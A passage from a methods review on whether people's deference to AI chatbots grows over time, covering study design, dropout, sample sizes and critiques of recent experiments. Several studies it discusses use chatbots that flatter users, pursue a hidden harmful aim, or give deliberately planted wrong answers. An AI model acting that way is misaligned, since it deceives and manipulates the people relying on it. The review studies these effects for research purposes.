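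The mix of questions also affects the average. Suppose people adopt 30% of wrong answers about cooking and 70% of wrong answers about medicines. If medicines go from 40% to 60% of the questions, the average rises from 46% to 54%, though neither rate has changed. Differences this large between questions are realistic. When Jones and colleagues gave students no feedback and chose the questions the students were least sure about, the students adopted the assistant's answer about nine times in ten. In their experiment with questions that students had already answered correctly and with near certainty, students adopted the assistant's answer less than half the time.

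The follow rate on wrong answers can also rise because the chatbot has improved and its remaining errors are mostly subtle. Suppose people adopt 30% of crude errors and 80% of subtle ones. If a chatbot makes equal numbers of each, they adopt 55% of its wrong answers. If its developer then removes most of the crude errors, so that four in five of those left are subtle, they adopt 70%. If its accuracy rose from 80% to 95% at the same time, users would adopt 3.5 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from 11.

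Average deference can rise because individuals have changed, because different people use AI, because they ask it different things, or because the AI is different. Someone who claims that deference is growing usually means that individuals have changed. On this reading, a person who got the same answer to the same question would be more likely to take the chatbot's word for it today than a year ago. The other changes can matter just as much. A health service that wants to know how many patients a chatbot will mislead should care about the number of heavy users, whether or not any of them has become more deferential.

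If researchers know the size of each group and its follow rate, they can work out how much each change contributed. Suppose heavy users again go from 30% to 50% of the sample, while their follow rate on wrong answers rises from 80% to 84% and light users' rate rises from 40% to 44%. The average rises by 12 points, from 52% to 64%. With the old mix of users it would have risen only to 56%, so 4 of the 12 points come from changes within the groups and 8 from the changing mix.

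### What each kind of study can identify

A repeated cross-section, in which researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time, shows how average deference has changed across the whole population, including people who have just started using AI. It doesn't show whether any individual has changed. Researchers can adjust for the mix of users, as above, but people also move between groups. If cautious people start using chatbots every day, average deference among heavy users will fall even though none of them has become more careful.

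A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, so newcomers can't alter its average. It also shows which people changed. A mean rise of 5 points could come from everyone rising by 5, or from one person in ten rising by 50 while the rest stayed the same. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed a dataset in which 240 people reported how accurate they expected an AI to be after each of 30 decisions. In 67.3% of cases, they repeated their previous number. An unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief, because people round their answers and may not bother to report a small change.

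A panel can only show change in something that researchers measured more than once. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people talk with a chatbot on five consecutive days, but tested only after the last session whether they would accept impossible suggestions from an AI. The results can therefore show differences between groups who used different versions of the chatbot, but not whether anyone became more accepting over the five days. Because every group used a chatbot, the results also can't show how people would have changed without one.

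Usage records cover far more people, and those people are asking questions they care about. But the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed don't show whether users clicked on a source or looked elsewhere. If users began opening links instead of asking the chatbot for its source, visible scrutiny would fall even though users were checking more. The records also came from two collections with different mixes of models. Scrutiny was visible in 30.3% of the relevant replies in the first collection and 25.2% in the second. If the first collection's share of the data fell from 80% to 40%, the combined rate would drop from 29.3% to 27.2% even if the rate within each collection stayed the same.

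To show that a person's deference has changed, researchers need records that link her conversations over months. They can't treat one long conversation as a short panel study. Biswas and Lin found that users who had just questioned an answer were more likely to question the next one, but this pattern became much weaker once the analysis allowed for some conversations attracting more scrutiny throughout.

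To find out whether using AI makes people more deferential, researchers have to separate the effect of using it from differences between users and non-users. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tried to isolate a similar effect, that of adopting ChatGPT on how people spent their time online, using American households' browsing records from 2021 to 2024. They used each household's browsing before ChatGPT appeared to estimate its exposure to ChatGPT, which served as what economists call an instrument for adoption. This method works only if earlier browsing affects later browsing solely by making adoption more likely, which researchers can't fully test. For example, households that looked up many facts in 2021 might have changed their habits anyway.

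Random assignment avoids that assumption. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered a trial for 10,000 people in France, in which half would be told to talk with an AI about personal matters every day for 28 days and half would carry on as usual. The trial's outcomes are loneliness and well-being, but the same design would work for deference. Some people will ignore the instructions, so researchers should compare the full groups as assigned. Suppose the encouraged group follows 62% of wrong AI answers and the other group 60%, and that encouragement raised the share of daily users from 30% to 50%. If encouragement affects deference only by changing use, daily use raised the follow rate by about 10 points (2 / 0.20) among people who took it up because of the encouragement.

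Researchers can also have people who already use AI stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They expect such studies to become more necessary as it becomes harder to find people who have never used AI. But giving up AI for two weeks may not reverse the effects of starting to use it. For example, if Nora has lost the habit of reading leaflets, she may not regain it in that time.

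Both kinds of trial show how using AI affects people, because the two groups in each trial live through the same months and product updates. But they don't show whether deference is rising in the population, which also depends on how many people use AI and how much they use it.

### Dropout and practice

People leave panels, often not at random. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, report that one American election panel lost 36% of its members in less than a year. Suppose the cautious half of a panel adopts 40% of wrong answers and the trusting half adopts 80%, for an average of 60%. If 40% of the cautious members leave and only 10% of the trusting ones do, the average rises to 64%, although no member's behavior has changed.

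Researchers can remove that error by comparing the remaining members with their own earlier results. They may still draw the wrong conclusion if the people who left were changing differently from those who stayed. Someone a chatbot has badly let down, for example, might stop believing it and also lose interest in a study about it. Deng and colleagues stress that researchers can't detect this bias from the panel alone, because they never see the missing answers.

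A refreshment sample can help estimate how panel members who dropped out would have answered. It is a new random sample that answers the same questions at the same time as a later round, or wave, of the panel. Suppose 70% of the original members remain and 60% of them adopt a particular wrong answer, while only 52% of the new sample do. If the new sample represents the full original panel, about 33% of those who left would have adopted that answer, since 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 33 is about 52.

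To estimate individual change as well, researchers need to know how the missing people's first and second answers were related. Deng and colleagues consider the simplest case, with two waves and a yes-or-no answer in each. Since each person also either stays or leaves, there are eight possible combinations. The panel and the new sample together provide seven constraints on their probabilities, so researchers must assume the eighth. In the model Deng and colleagues favour, the first and second answers may each affect the chance of leaving, but the effect of one doesn't depend on the other. In simulations where this was true, the method recovered the correct values. A common alternative, which assumes that leaving depends only on answers the researchers have seen, gave badly wrong ones.

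However, new recruits also differ from panel members because they have never done the tasks before. If panel members adopt fewer wrong answers, they may have become suspicious of the study or better at the questions. Survey researchers call such an effect panel conditioning. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes a way to isolate it. After a survey about news, a random group of 1,000 panel members received no more questions on the subject for months, while 10,855 others were invited to six further surveys on it. Both groups and a set of new recruits then took the same survey. Pew found no evidence that answering repeatedly had changed people's news habits, although joining the panel seemed to make people slightly more likely to register to vote. These results are less reassuring for tests with planted errors than for opinion surveys,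 because a participant who spots one error has reason to look for more.

### Changing words, and age, period and generation

A survey question can stay the same while its meaning changes. In 2022, someone who said she checked things on Google probably meant she read web pages. Today she may mean she reads the AI summary above them. Even if the share of people who say they check what a chatbot tells them stays level, far fewer may be checking it against anything other than AI.

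Translation causes a similar problem. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 12-item questionnaire about dependence on language models and had to drop one item, which included the statement "I use it solely as a tool." That phrase may also change meaning within one language as tools begin to hold conversations and make purchases. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about particular acts, such as whether people opened a leaflet or rang a pharmacist after the last health answer they received. If researchers have to reword a question, they can give a random half of the sample the old wording for one more wave to measure the effect of the new wording.

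Differences between age groups are also hard to interpret. If 25-year-olds adopt more wrong answers than 65-year-olds, people may defer less as they age, or those born around 2000 may defer more throughout their lives. Following both groups for years doesn't show which is true, because the world changes too. Suppose people of all ages have the same follow rate, and it rises by one point a year. Events during the period may have affected everyone equally, but the figures would be identical if people gained a point with each year of age and those born each year started one point higher than those born the year before. Age is always the current year minus the year of birth, so no amount of data can separate steady effects of all three without a further assumption.

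Ageing hardly matters in a study that lasts a year, but experience with AI raises the same difficulty. The time since Nora first used a chatbot is today's date minus the date she started. If people who started in 2023 defer more than those who started in 2026, three more years of use may have made them more trusting, or enthusiasts may have signed up first. Randomly assigning people to use AI more or less can separate these explanations, because it changes how much experience they gain over the same months.

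### A workable design

Researchers could recruit a random sample of adults, including people who rarely use chatbots, and measure each person's deference at the start, after six months and after a year. They would also recruit a new sample every six months. The new samples would show how dropout had affected the old ones, and would include people who had only recently begun to use AI. A random half of each sample would skip the six-month wave. If the two halves responded differently at twelve months, practice would be a likely reason.

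In each wave, participants would get answers from the current version of a popular chatbot and from a reference assistant whose model never changes during the study. The researchers would need to hold their own copy of the reference model. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 for some of their experiments, and nobody can now repeat those with the same model because OpenAI has retired it. Hidden instructions would make both assistants give wrong answers to certain questions, and both would appear in the same plain window so that participants couldn't tell which was older.

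Suppose participants adopt 60% of the planted errors from each assistant at the start. A year later, they adopt 65% from the frozen assistant and 72% from the current chatbot. The frozen assistant hasn't changed, so it can't have caused the 5-point rise. The 7-point gap suggests that the newer chatbot presents errors more convincingly. However, people may come to find the frozen assistant's style old-fashioned and believe it less, in which case the 5 points would understate how much they had changed. The researchers should also ask the current chatbot the questions without hidden instructions, to record how accurate it is.

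A third set of answers would be attributed to a pharmacist or another suitable expert. If the share of errors people adopt rises by 5 points for both the AI and the pharmacist, people have become more willing to accept advice in general, though perhaps only within the study. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows that such comparisons are practical. Its 1,364 participants included a group with no AI, and it compared how inclined people were to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family. But it did not measure whose wrong answers they would accept.

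Each wave might consist of 90 short questions spread over a week. Each source would answer 30 of them, ten incorrectly. Participants can't get the same questions every time, because they might remember them or have looked them up. The researchers would prepare three sets and test them beforehand on people who get no advice, so that the sets are equally difficult and the planted errors equally tempting. They would also vary which set each person gets in which wave, so that if one set still turned out to be easier, it would affect every wave equally.

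Researchers would also need to vary the order of right and wrong answers. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), an experiment on cybersecurity advice, varied the order of its five tasks, but a reliable chatbot always helped with the first three and an unreliable one with the last two. People's reactions to the bad advice may therefore have depended on fatigue, or on trust built up during the first three tasks.

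Stakes and timing also have to stay the same. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people consulted the AI less and overrode it more often when they were paid for accuracy, so a larger bonus in the second year could look like a fall in deference. People may also favour whatever they have just been using. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) acknowledges this possibility in its early experiments, in which people had just talked to an AI or a person when they said which they would rather confide in. A follow-up study lasted a month.

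Participants should be free to check answers, unlike the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, who were told not to use outside sources. The study's website could include a search box and a library of leaflets, and record what people open. Participants who agree could install a browser extension that logs visits to other sites during the test. The extension would miss phone calls to a pharmacist, so the researchers would have to ask about those. Being watched may make people more careful, but that shouldn't create a trend if the monitoring is the same in every wave.

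Finally, the researchers would randomly pick two groups before the last wave. They would encourage one to use AI every day for a month and pay the other to give it up for two weeks. Everyone else would carry on as usual, and the researchers would use their results to estimate how people change without either intervention.

Zhao and colleagues' trial shows how hard it can be to withhold AI. Their browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and they checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Even so, 19% of those in the two-week group who finished broke the rules. Completion rates also differed, at 86% in the two-week group and 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. The trial enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, who may depend on it less than others do.

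### When to tell participants about the errors

In a single-session study, researchers can correct false beliefs straight away. At the end of the cybersecurity experiment, the researchers revealed that one chatbot had given bad advice, taught participants the correct advice and let them withdraw their data without losing their pay. If researchers did this after every wave of a panel study, they would change the deference they were trying to measure.

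In Jones and colleagues' experiments, deference fell quickly when students got feedback. When an assistant was always wrong and students learned the right answer after each conversation, the share who gave in to it when it disagreed with them fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. Without feedback, the share did not change systematically.

Learning about deception may also affect how people see AI in general. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, then revealed the aim. People trusted AI assistants less afterwards than before the study, even if they had seen no warnings during the conversation. The study didn't measure general trust between the conversation and the reveal, so either one could have caused the fall. In a panel, the effects of both would carry over into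 the next wave.

The researchers therefore have to wait until each person's last wave to correct the planted errors, which leaves some people with false beliefs for up to a year. That is acceptable only if the beliefs are harmless. A planted error about whether two real medicines are safe together could injure someone long before the researchers corrected it. They could use invented medicines instead, with leaflets in the study's library that give the right answer, but participants would then have no memory of a doctor's warning to weigh against the AI's answer, so we would learn less about cases like Nora's. Dangerous errors about real medicines belong in separate single-session experiments, with new participants each time and a correction the same day.

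Researchers should tell participants at the start that some of the information may be false, as Jones and colleagues did in their experiments. The warning may make participants more careful, but it can be the same in every wave. At the end of their participation, everyone, including those who drop out, should receive a list of the questions with the right answers. Akbulut and colleagues' debriefing also included people who left early. Each participant stays for only a year, so nobody has to wait longer than that for the answers, even if the whole study runs for ten.

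*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study that withheld AI from 11 workers in South Korea, told participants beforehand that they could quit, because giving up AI at work might cause them stress. Anyone who relies on AI because of a disability shouldn't have to lose it for a study. People who find it hardest to manage without AI will probably quit most often, and they may also be the most deferential. Researchers should still ask those who quit to complete the last wave, and count them in the group they were assigned to.

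### How many people the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a mean rise of 5 percentage points in the follow rate on the frozen assistant's wrong answers, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. The number of people who must complete both waves is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding a change when there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning the study would detect a true 5-point change four times out of five. The researchers need to recruit 245 participants if 20% drop out, and 307 if 36% do, as in the election panel.

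The 25 points are an assumption. Smith and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs moved on a 100-point scale and found a standard deviation of 25.0 points without warnings and 22.6 with them. They measured change in one belief after one conversation, so a pilot study would have to show whether follow rates vary as much over a year.

The number of planted errors affects this figure. Suppose a participant has a 60% chance of adopting each wrong answer and never changes. With five errors per wave, chance alone would give the difference between two waves a standard deviation of 31 points (100 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5)). With ten errors, it would be 22 points, which leaves some room for real differences in how people change. Each source in the design therefore gives ten wrong answers.

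Comparisons need more people. To show that following has risen more for the AI than for the pharmacist, the researchers would compare two changes in each person. If those changes were unrelated, 392 people would need to complete the study. Detecting a 5-point difference between people encouraged to use AI and people who weren't would also take 392 in each group. If encouragement altered the behaviour of only half the group, the difference would shrink to 2.5 points and each group would need 1,568. Fréget and colleagues expected 8,000 people to finish their study, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or 1.5 points if the standard deviation were 25.

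A study with 196 completers would also leave considerable uncertainty. If it found a mean rise of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. The researchers could conclude that deference probably hadn't risen by 5 points or more, but not that it had stayed the same.

### Which results would count as growth

Suppose that at the start, participants adopt 85% of the frozen assistant's right answers, 60% of its wrong ones and 55% of the pharmacist's wrong ones. The table shows four possible results a year later, assuming that the samples are large enough and that the researchers have ruled out dropout and practice as explanations.

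| AI's right answers adopted | AI's wrong answers adopted | Pharmacist's wrong answers adopted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 55% | Deference to AI has grown |
| 92% | 50% | 55% | Deference is better warranted |
| 90% | 66% | 61% | People accept more advice from any source |
| 85% | 60% | 55% | No change in how people respond |

In the last case, people might still follow more of the current chatbot's answers than before because the chatbot has become more accurate or more convincing. The follow rate in the population could also rise because more people had become heavy users. Neither increase would show that individuals had become more deferential.

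The result in the first row isn't necessarily bad. If the frozen assistant is right two thirds of the time, participants who adopt 90% of its right answers and 66% of its wrong ones gain more true beliefs than false ones compared with the year before. They may also have good reason to defer more. If chatbots have become more accurate about medicines and Nora has learned this from independent tests, she should give their answers more weight. She will then accept more planted errors, because the researchers have made the assistant less reliable than the chatbots she knows.

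To find out whether growing deference is warranted in this way, the researchers could include some topics where chatbots have improved and some where they haven't. Suppose the current chatbot's accuracy has risen from 85% to 95% on common medicines but stayed at 60% on rare ones. If participants defer more about common medicines only, they are responding to a real improvement, whether or not they could explain it. If they also defer more about rare ones, their trust has grown on a topic where the chatbot is no more accurate than before.

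The researchers need to assess changes in checking separately from changes in the adoption of wrong answers. Participants might adopt the same share of wrong answers as before but open half as many leaflets. If the leaflets they no longer open would only have confirmed right answers, they have saved time without missing more errors. If they used to catch errors by reading those leaflets and now catch as many without them, they have become better judges of the answers. The researchers could distinguish these cases by looking at whether people stopped opening leaflets for questions the assistant got right or for questions it got wrong.

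## Studies that follow the same users over days and weeks

A few research teams have followed the same AI users for five days to a month. They mostly asked about attitudes, such as how competent people think a chatbot is. Some also recorded behaviour, such as whether people acted on its advice. They rarely tested whether people accept the chatbot's errors, though that would be the most direct evidence about overreliance.

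### Higher ratings after five days

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh every day, the memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the profile version received a description based on a long questionnaire that everyone had completed beforehand. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot and how willing they were to act on that day's advice.

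People's ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.14 steps per conversation on an 11-step scale, or a little over half a step between the first day and the last. Their willingness to act on its advice rose by about 0.08 points per conversation on a seven-point scale, or a third of a point in total. They also found it more useful and felt closer to it. These changes are small, and they appeared in all three groups, so personalisation doesn't explain them. Ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed level, so people weren't simply giving everything higher marks as the week went on.

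Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to repeated exposure, but the topic also changed every day. People described their ideal relationship on the first day and planned a difficult conversation with someone in their lives on the fifth. The researchers list the topics in a numbered order and don't mention varying it. Advice about a specific upcoming conversation is easier to act on than advice about relationships in general, so people might have been more willing to act on the fifth day's advice even if they had never used the chatbot before.

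To separate the effect of topic from the effect of exposure, the researchers could have introduced some people to the chatbot on the fifth day, with that day's topic. If these newcomers had given the same ratings as people having their fifth conversation, the topic would be a better explanation than exposure. A group without AI couldn't provide this comparison, because people who haven't used a chatbot can't rate it.

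Some of the increase may also have come from a bad first impression wearing off. After the first conversation, people were less willing to act on advice from the memory version (by 0.34 points) and the profile version (by 0.39 points) than from the control version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you can feel intrusive. This may be true of the profile version, but the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that both versions also had different instructions from the control version, which may explain the gap. Willingness then rose faster with the profile version than with the control version, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

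The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives some reason to doubt that willingness to act on advice keeps rising. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, and after each one they reported, among other things, how helpful it was and whether they intended to act on the advice. The only rating that rose was how well people felt the chatbot understood them, although it kept no memory between conversations. These participants chose their topics from a list, while those in the five-day study followed a daily schedule. The topics may therefore explain some of the increase in the five-day study, but the two studies also used different chatbots and questions.

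### Whom people would ask for advice

The three-week trial tested whether a sycophantic chatbot competes with friends and family. It randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot that supported their views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, or no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants with a chatbot reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from it and from people close to them.

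People were still more inclined to ask friends and family than a chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so we can attribute this difference to the chatbot's behaviour. The difference appeared early and persisted for the rest of the trial, which shows that people are more willing to consult some chatbots than others but doesn't show that they become more willing the longer they use one.

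The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so it provides no weekly figures for comparison. The question about AI also changed, from chatbots in general in the first survey to the chatbot each person had been using in the weekly ones. Someone who thought poorly of chatbots in general but liked that one would give different answers even if her opinions had stayed the same.

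Akbulut and colleagues' study has the same problem. Before the first conversation, they asked people how comfortable they would be seeking advice from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but at the end they asked about the chatbot people had used that week. After adjustment for earlier answers, people in the control group were more comfortable at the end asking that chatbot than asking a friend (by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale) or an expert (by 0.66 points). The change in the question may explain some of this preference. People who used the profile version were more comfortable asking experts than the control group was, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to put people off human advice in every case.

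The sycophancy researchers also estimated why people were more willing to consult the sycophantic chatbot. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the 0.37-point difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap, as when someone who feels understood also finds the conversation more helpful. Certainty didn't explain the difference, since people with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. Because the researchers randomized only which chatbot people used, these feelings may not have caused the difference. Some people may have felt understood because they already liked the chatbot for other reasons.

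A person can consult a chatbot constantly without deferring to it, especially if it is sycophantic. Suppose Nora has decided to stop visiting her sister, and a chatbot tells her she is right. She hasn't put its judgment ahead of her own, because the two agree. But flattery may make her more receptive when the chatbot suggests something new. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with changing a student's answer. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary how much flattery each student received.

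The neutral chatbot was also unusual. The researchers used a second AI step to remove any praise or agreement from its replies, because ordinary language models tend to be sycophantic. A typical chatbot probably falls between the two versions, so making it more sycophantic might change people's willingness to consult it by less than 0.37 points.

In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 500 people tried all three styles and chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. If people choose chatbots this way, they may come to rely on one for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

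### Acting on the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied what people did in the weeks after a conversation with an AI. They recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, who each had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 participants answered a follow-up survey.

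Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot was told to be especially careful, whether it was told to give concrete advice, and whether it had personal information about the user. Only personal information made a clear difference, raising the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

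The hobby group's result makes the 75.6% less striking. Six in ten people said they followed suggestions about a hobby, and many of them may be reporting that they did something easy and pleasant. We also can't attribute the 16-point difference to greater deference, because someone with a problem has more reason to act than someone chatting about gardening.

These figures also rely on people's own reports. Nora could truthfully say she followed the chatbot's advice to see her doctor even if she had already planned to go. But people were somewhat more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't mostly doing what they had already planned. Those who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were also more likely to report later that they had. This gives some support for using Akbulut and colleagues' daily question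 about willingness to act, though it doesn't show that a rise of a third of a point would change what anyone does.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't rely on AI any less when more is at stake. More than 60% of people followed advice even when its stakes were rated as high by GPT-4o, the same model that had given the advice. However, people with the most severe problems followed advice least often, at 62%. It may also be reasonable to follow advice about a serious matter if the advice is good, and the researchers used a filter to replace any reply that seemed potentially harmful before the participant could see it. When they reviewed the replaced replies, they found that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one that might have contained harmful advice. The study therefore shows that people report acting on mostly sound advice, but not whether they would have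 acted on bad advice.

People who had used chatbots more before the study were slightly more likely to follow the advice, but this correlation doesn't show that their experience caused the difference.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system had disrupted this trust by making the system harder to understand and control. So an update that makes a system more accurate may make experienced users trust it less, at least for a while.

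The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might accept that a route is the most efficient but change it so that a driver can get home for dinner. She would be relying on the system less while still believing its claim about efficiency, and a researcher who measured deference by counting overrides would miss that she still believed it.

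This study covers a much longer period than the others, but it relies on people's accounts of how their trust developed, not on measurements taken along the way. People who trust a system now may remember trusting it less at first, even if they didn't. Planners can also often see whether the lorries arrived on time, whereas Nora seldom learns whether a chatbot was right about her medicines, so chatbot users may not learn a system's flaws as well as these experts did.

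### Agreement, questioning and unaided skill

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for a month and tested how well they could tell real news from fake without AI. Participants had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake, then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged some new items alone. The researchers let the chatbot search the web and instructed it to persuade people of the right answer. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 who failed attention checks, leaving 67. Everyone used the AI, so there was no control group to show how people would have changed without it.

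Talking with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The gain was 22.4 points in the first session and 26.1 in the last, and Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have become more persuasive over time. But the gain was larger in the last session because accuracy before the conversations had fallen by 6.8 points. Accuracy after the conversations also fell, by about three points (−6.8 + 26.1 − 22.4).

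The researchers measured agreement by searching the conversations for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense". By this measure, users' agreement with the chatbot rose to 28.5% in the last session. The paper gives the starting figure as 20.9% in its main results but as 23.0% in a figure caption and the discussion, so the increase was either 7.6 or 5.5 percentage points. Most of the increase came by the second session, and the rise after that could be due to chance.

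Users may have agreed more without becoming more deferential, because the chatbot's behavior also changed. The rate at which it questioned users fell from 36.0% to 25.7%, while the rate at which it offered its own analysis rose from 16.9% to 24.8%. People don't usually answer a question with "you're right", so this change would have given users more opportunities to agree even if they were no more inclined to do so.

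Users also questioned the chatbot more at the end of the month than at the start. The rate rose from 12.8% in the first session to 17.7% in the second, then fell to 15.6%. Only the initial rise was statistically clear. A figure caption describes questioning as declining, and the discussion gives different numbers, from 15.6% to 19.9% in the early weeks. None of these numbers supports Rani and colleagues' claim that users moved from active questioning to passive acceptance. At most, users agreed more while continuing to ask questions.

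In this study's best-known result, people became worse at judging news without help. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. But they took these tests straight after talking with the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still in the habit of waiting for its verdict. The test at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Neither test suggests that people learned to spot fake news from the chatbot.

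The larger fall in accuracy came almost entirely from fake items. If people had simply become readier to call any item real, their accuracy on real items should have risen. It didn't, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones. However, people saw different items in each session, so a harder set in the last one could have caused some of the decline, as could boredom with the task. A comparison group that judged the same items without ever using the chatbot would have shown how much of the fall was due to AI.

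Few studies test how well people perform without AI. As de Jong points out, most research on repeated use measures whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason without it. He cites a study of chess players in which some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use the AI's feedback.

Rani and colleagues also classified the 67 participants by their written answers about what the AI had taught them and how they had responded to it. They classified 18 as sceptics who gained confidence in the AI, 14 as increasingly dependent on it, and eight as increasingly sceptical. The other 27 were classified as consistently collaborative or consistently self-reliant. If these categories are sound, the average hides changes in opposite directions. But the paper uses the same participant, with some of the same remarks, as an example of both growing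 scepticism and growing dependence. The participant reported being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. That could be a complaint about the chatbot or an admission of dependence, so it is hard to know how many people belong in each group.

### Whether people accept more errors

None of this shows whether people became more willing to believe wrong answers. Rani and colleagues began with 55 news items and removed the six that their AI system had misjudged. When users' first answers were wrong, they changed them in 81% of conversations, and when their first answers were right, they kept them in 99%. Because the chatbot argued for the truth, users could have done this well by believing everything it said, so the results don't show whether anyone could have noticed a mistake.

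Of these studies, only the one by Akbulut and colleagues directly tested whether people accept errors. After the fifth conversation, the researchers asked people to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. People could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers considered half of these suggestions impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal, and counted how many of the impossible ones each person included.

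They offered ten cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use on the list was valid. Someone whose other answers were all valid could gain ten cents by adding a doubtful suggestion, but would lose $2 if it was invalid. To maximise her payment, she should have added it only if she was more than 95% sure that it would work (2 / 2.10). Including an impossible use is therefore fairly good evidence that a person believed the suggestion or hadn't thought about it. However, some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. One was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do.

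People who had used the memory version included 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and people who had used the profile version included 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about a quarter of a suggestion fewer to just over half a suggestion more, so personalisation probably didn't have a large effect on this task. It might still have affected people's acceptance of bad advice about relationships, the subject they had spent the week discussing with the chatbot.

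People did the paperclip task only once, so the comparison can't show whether their acceptance of errors rose during the week. The researchers could have tested this by randomly assigning half the participants to do the task before the first conversation and the other half to do it after the last. Comparing the halves would have shown whether acceptance had changed, without anyone seeing the suggestions twice.

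The table compares what the four chatbot studies can show about change over time.

| Study | Attitudes | Behaviour | Acceptance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, five days | Small rise in perceived competence and willingness to act on advice | People disclosed more about themselves | Tested only at the end |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, three weeks | Small rise in feeling understood, but not in willingness to act on advice | No effect of sycophancy on time spent with other people | Not tested |
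| Rani and colleagues, four weeks | Changes in different directions | More agreement, and lower accuracy alone after using AI | Not tested |
| Luettgau and colleagues, two to three weeks | No repeated measure of trust in AI | Advice-following reported once | Not tested |

Attitudes are the only one of the three in which researchers have shown growing confidence in the AI. These changes are small, and the two studies that repeatedly asked people about their willingness to act on advice got different results. The clearest changes in behaviour were in how people talked to the chatbot and how they performed without it, but neither measures deference directly. None of these studies measured the same people's acceptance of a chatbot's errors at two points weeks apart.

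Repeated measurement within a single session doesn't suggest that people accept more errors through exposure alone. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students relied heavily on the assistant from the first few questions, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. If most people already give a chatbot's answers a lot of weight when they join a study, a few more weeks of use may have little further effect. Their deference may have grown when they first began using chatbots, or they may have trusted chatbots from the start. A study of experienced users can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers would need to recruit people who have barely used a chatbot and test them before they start using one regularly.

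## Trends in conversation records and opinion surveys

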